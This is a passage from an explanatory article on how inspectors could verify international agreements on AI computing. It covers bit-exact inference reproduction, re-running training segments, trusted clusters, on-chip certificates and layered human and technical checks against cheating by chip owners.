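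In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of these differences are predictable. Two chips of the same type gave bit-for-bit identical output when they ran the same software with the same settings and handled the same number of requests at once. The owner would only have to log one extra number each time, the number of requests in the batch. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the outputs of several types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so inspectors might not need to own the same hardware.

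The rounding also helps to detect hidden work, because slipping an undeclared request into a batch usually changes the rounding of the declared ones. But when the chips were processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size no longer affected the result, so an extra request would not show up in the output. The tests also covered only inference.

For training, Baker and colleagues suggest re-running random segments of the training run and checking that the results roughly match. An owner might pass this check with a fake record, without having done the work, so inspectors would need further tests. Re-running proves more than any reading from a cable, because it links a particular model to particular code and data.

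It also needs the owner's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing the work in a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply the computers and protect them from tampering. The owner would control the surrounding room, search people as they leave, block radio signals and let out little more than the verdict. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order", and few governments would send a military system's code to such a cluster. At military sites, inspectors would probably have to rely more on power meters and limits on the links.

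### Monitors inside the chips

A chip could in principle keep the record itself. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues suggest using it to make chips sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which result. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties put secret data into one agreed program without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

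Such certificates would reveal more about a chip's work than any outside sensor, and the owner could keep most of the details private. But the owner has the chip and can spend as long as needed attacking it. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of these technologies. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after the chip has left the factory. China and the United States would also have to trust each other's chips to report accurately.

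Older chips may lack adequate protection. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A cheaper option is to put a secure processor next to each existing chip, inside an enclosure that might destroy the chip if someone opens it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Some proposals would make chips block forbidden work. This would also disable chips in undeclared sites, which no other device in this section can do. But whoever controls the permission could shut down another country's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

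### Combining the checks

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions. Did the owner do the work it declared? Was that work allowed? Did the declared chips do anything else? Does the owner have chips it hasn't declared? An owner who wants to cheat will exploit whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering, so a verification system has to answer all four well.

They propose six layers of checks, each of which should eventually be able to answer all four questions alone:

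- security features in the chips
- network taps
- power meters and other physical sensors, together with re-running
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If three layers each had a 70% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent", which seems fair for the technical ones. It is more doubtful for whistleblowers and interviews, since a government that can frighten engineers into silence weakens both. Several layers also use re-running, so a flaw in the trusted cluster would weaken more than one of them.

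The checks on people need the least preparation. Evading the technical checks will probably remain possible until researchers solve many problems, and Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break these checks. The experiments of 2026 have started to address those problems. In another large study of verification, published in 2025, Harack and colleagues thought that states could verify agreements about AI in data centres after a few years of serious effort. They also proposed the "digital perimeter", a record of all traffic in and out of a cluster, which Cankaya and colleagues have since worked out in detail.

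That estimate looks reasonable for large declared sites where both governments allow access. The main parts exist at least as designs or laboratory tests, though nobody has shown them working together at a site with 100,000 chips and an owner determined to cheat. Until someone does, inspectors can make up for weaker technology with more access. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that people on site, cameras and sensors could keep monitored chips under control. If the checks leave doubt, someone can cut the power to the whole site from a single point, because all the chips are in one building.
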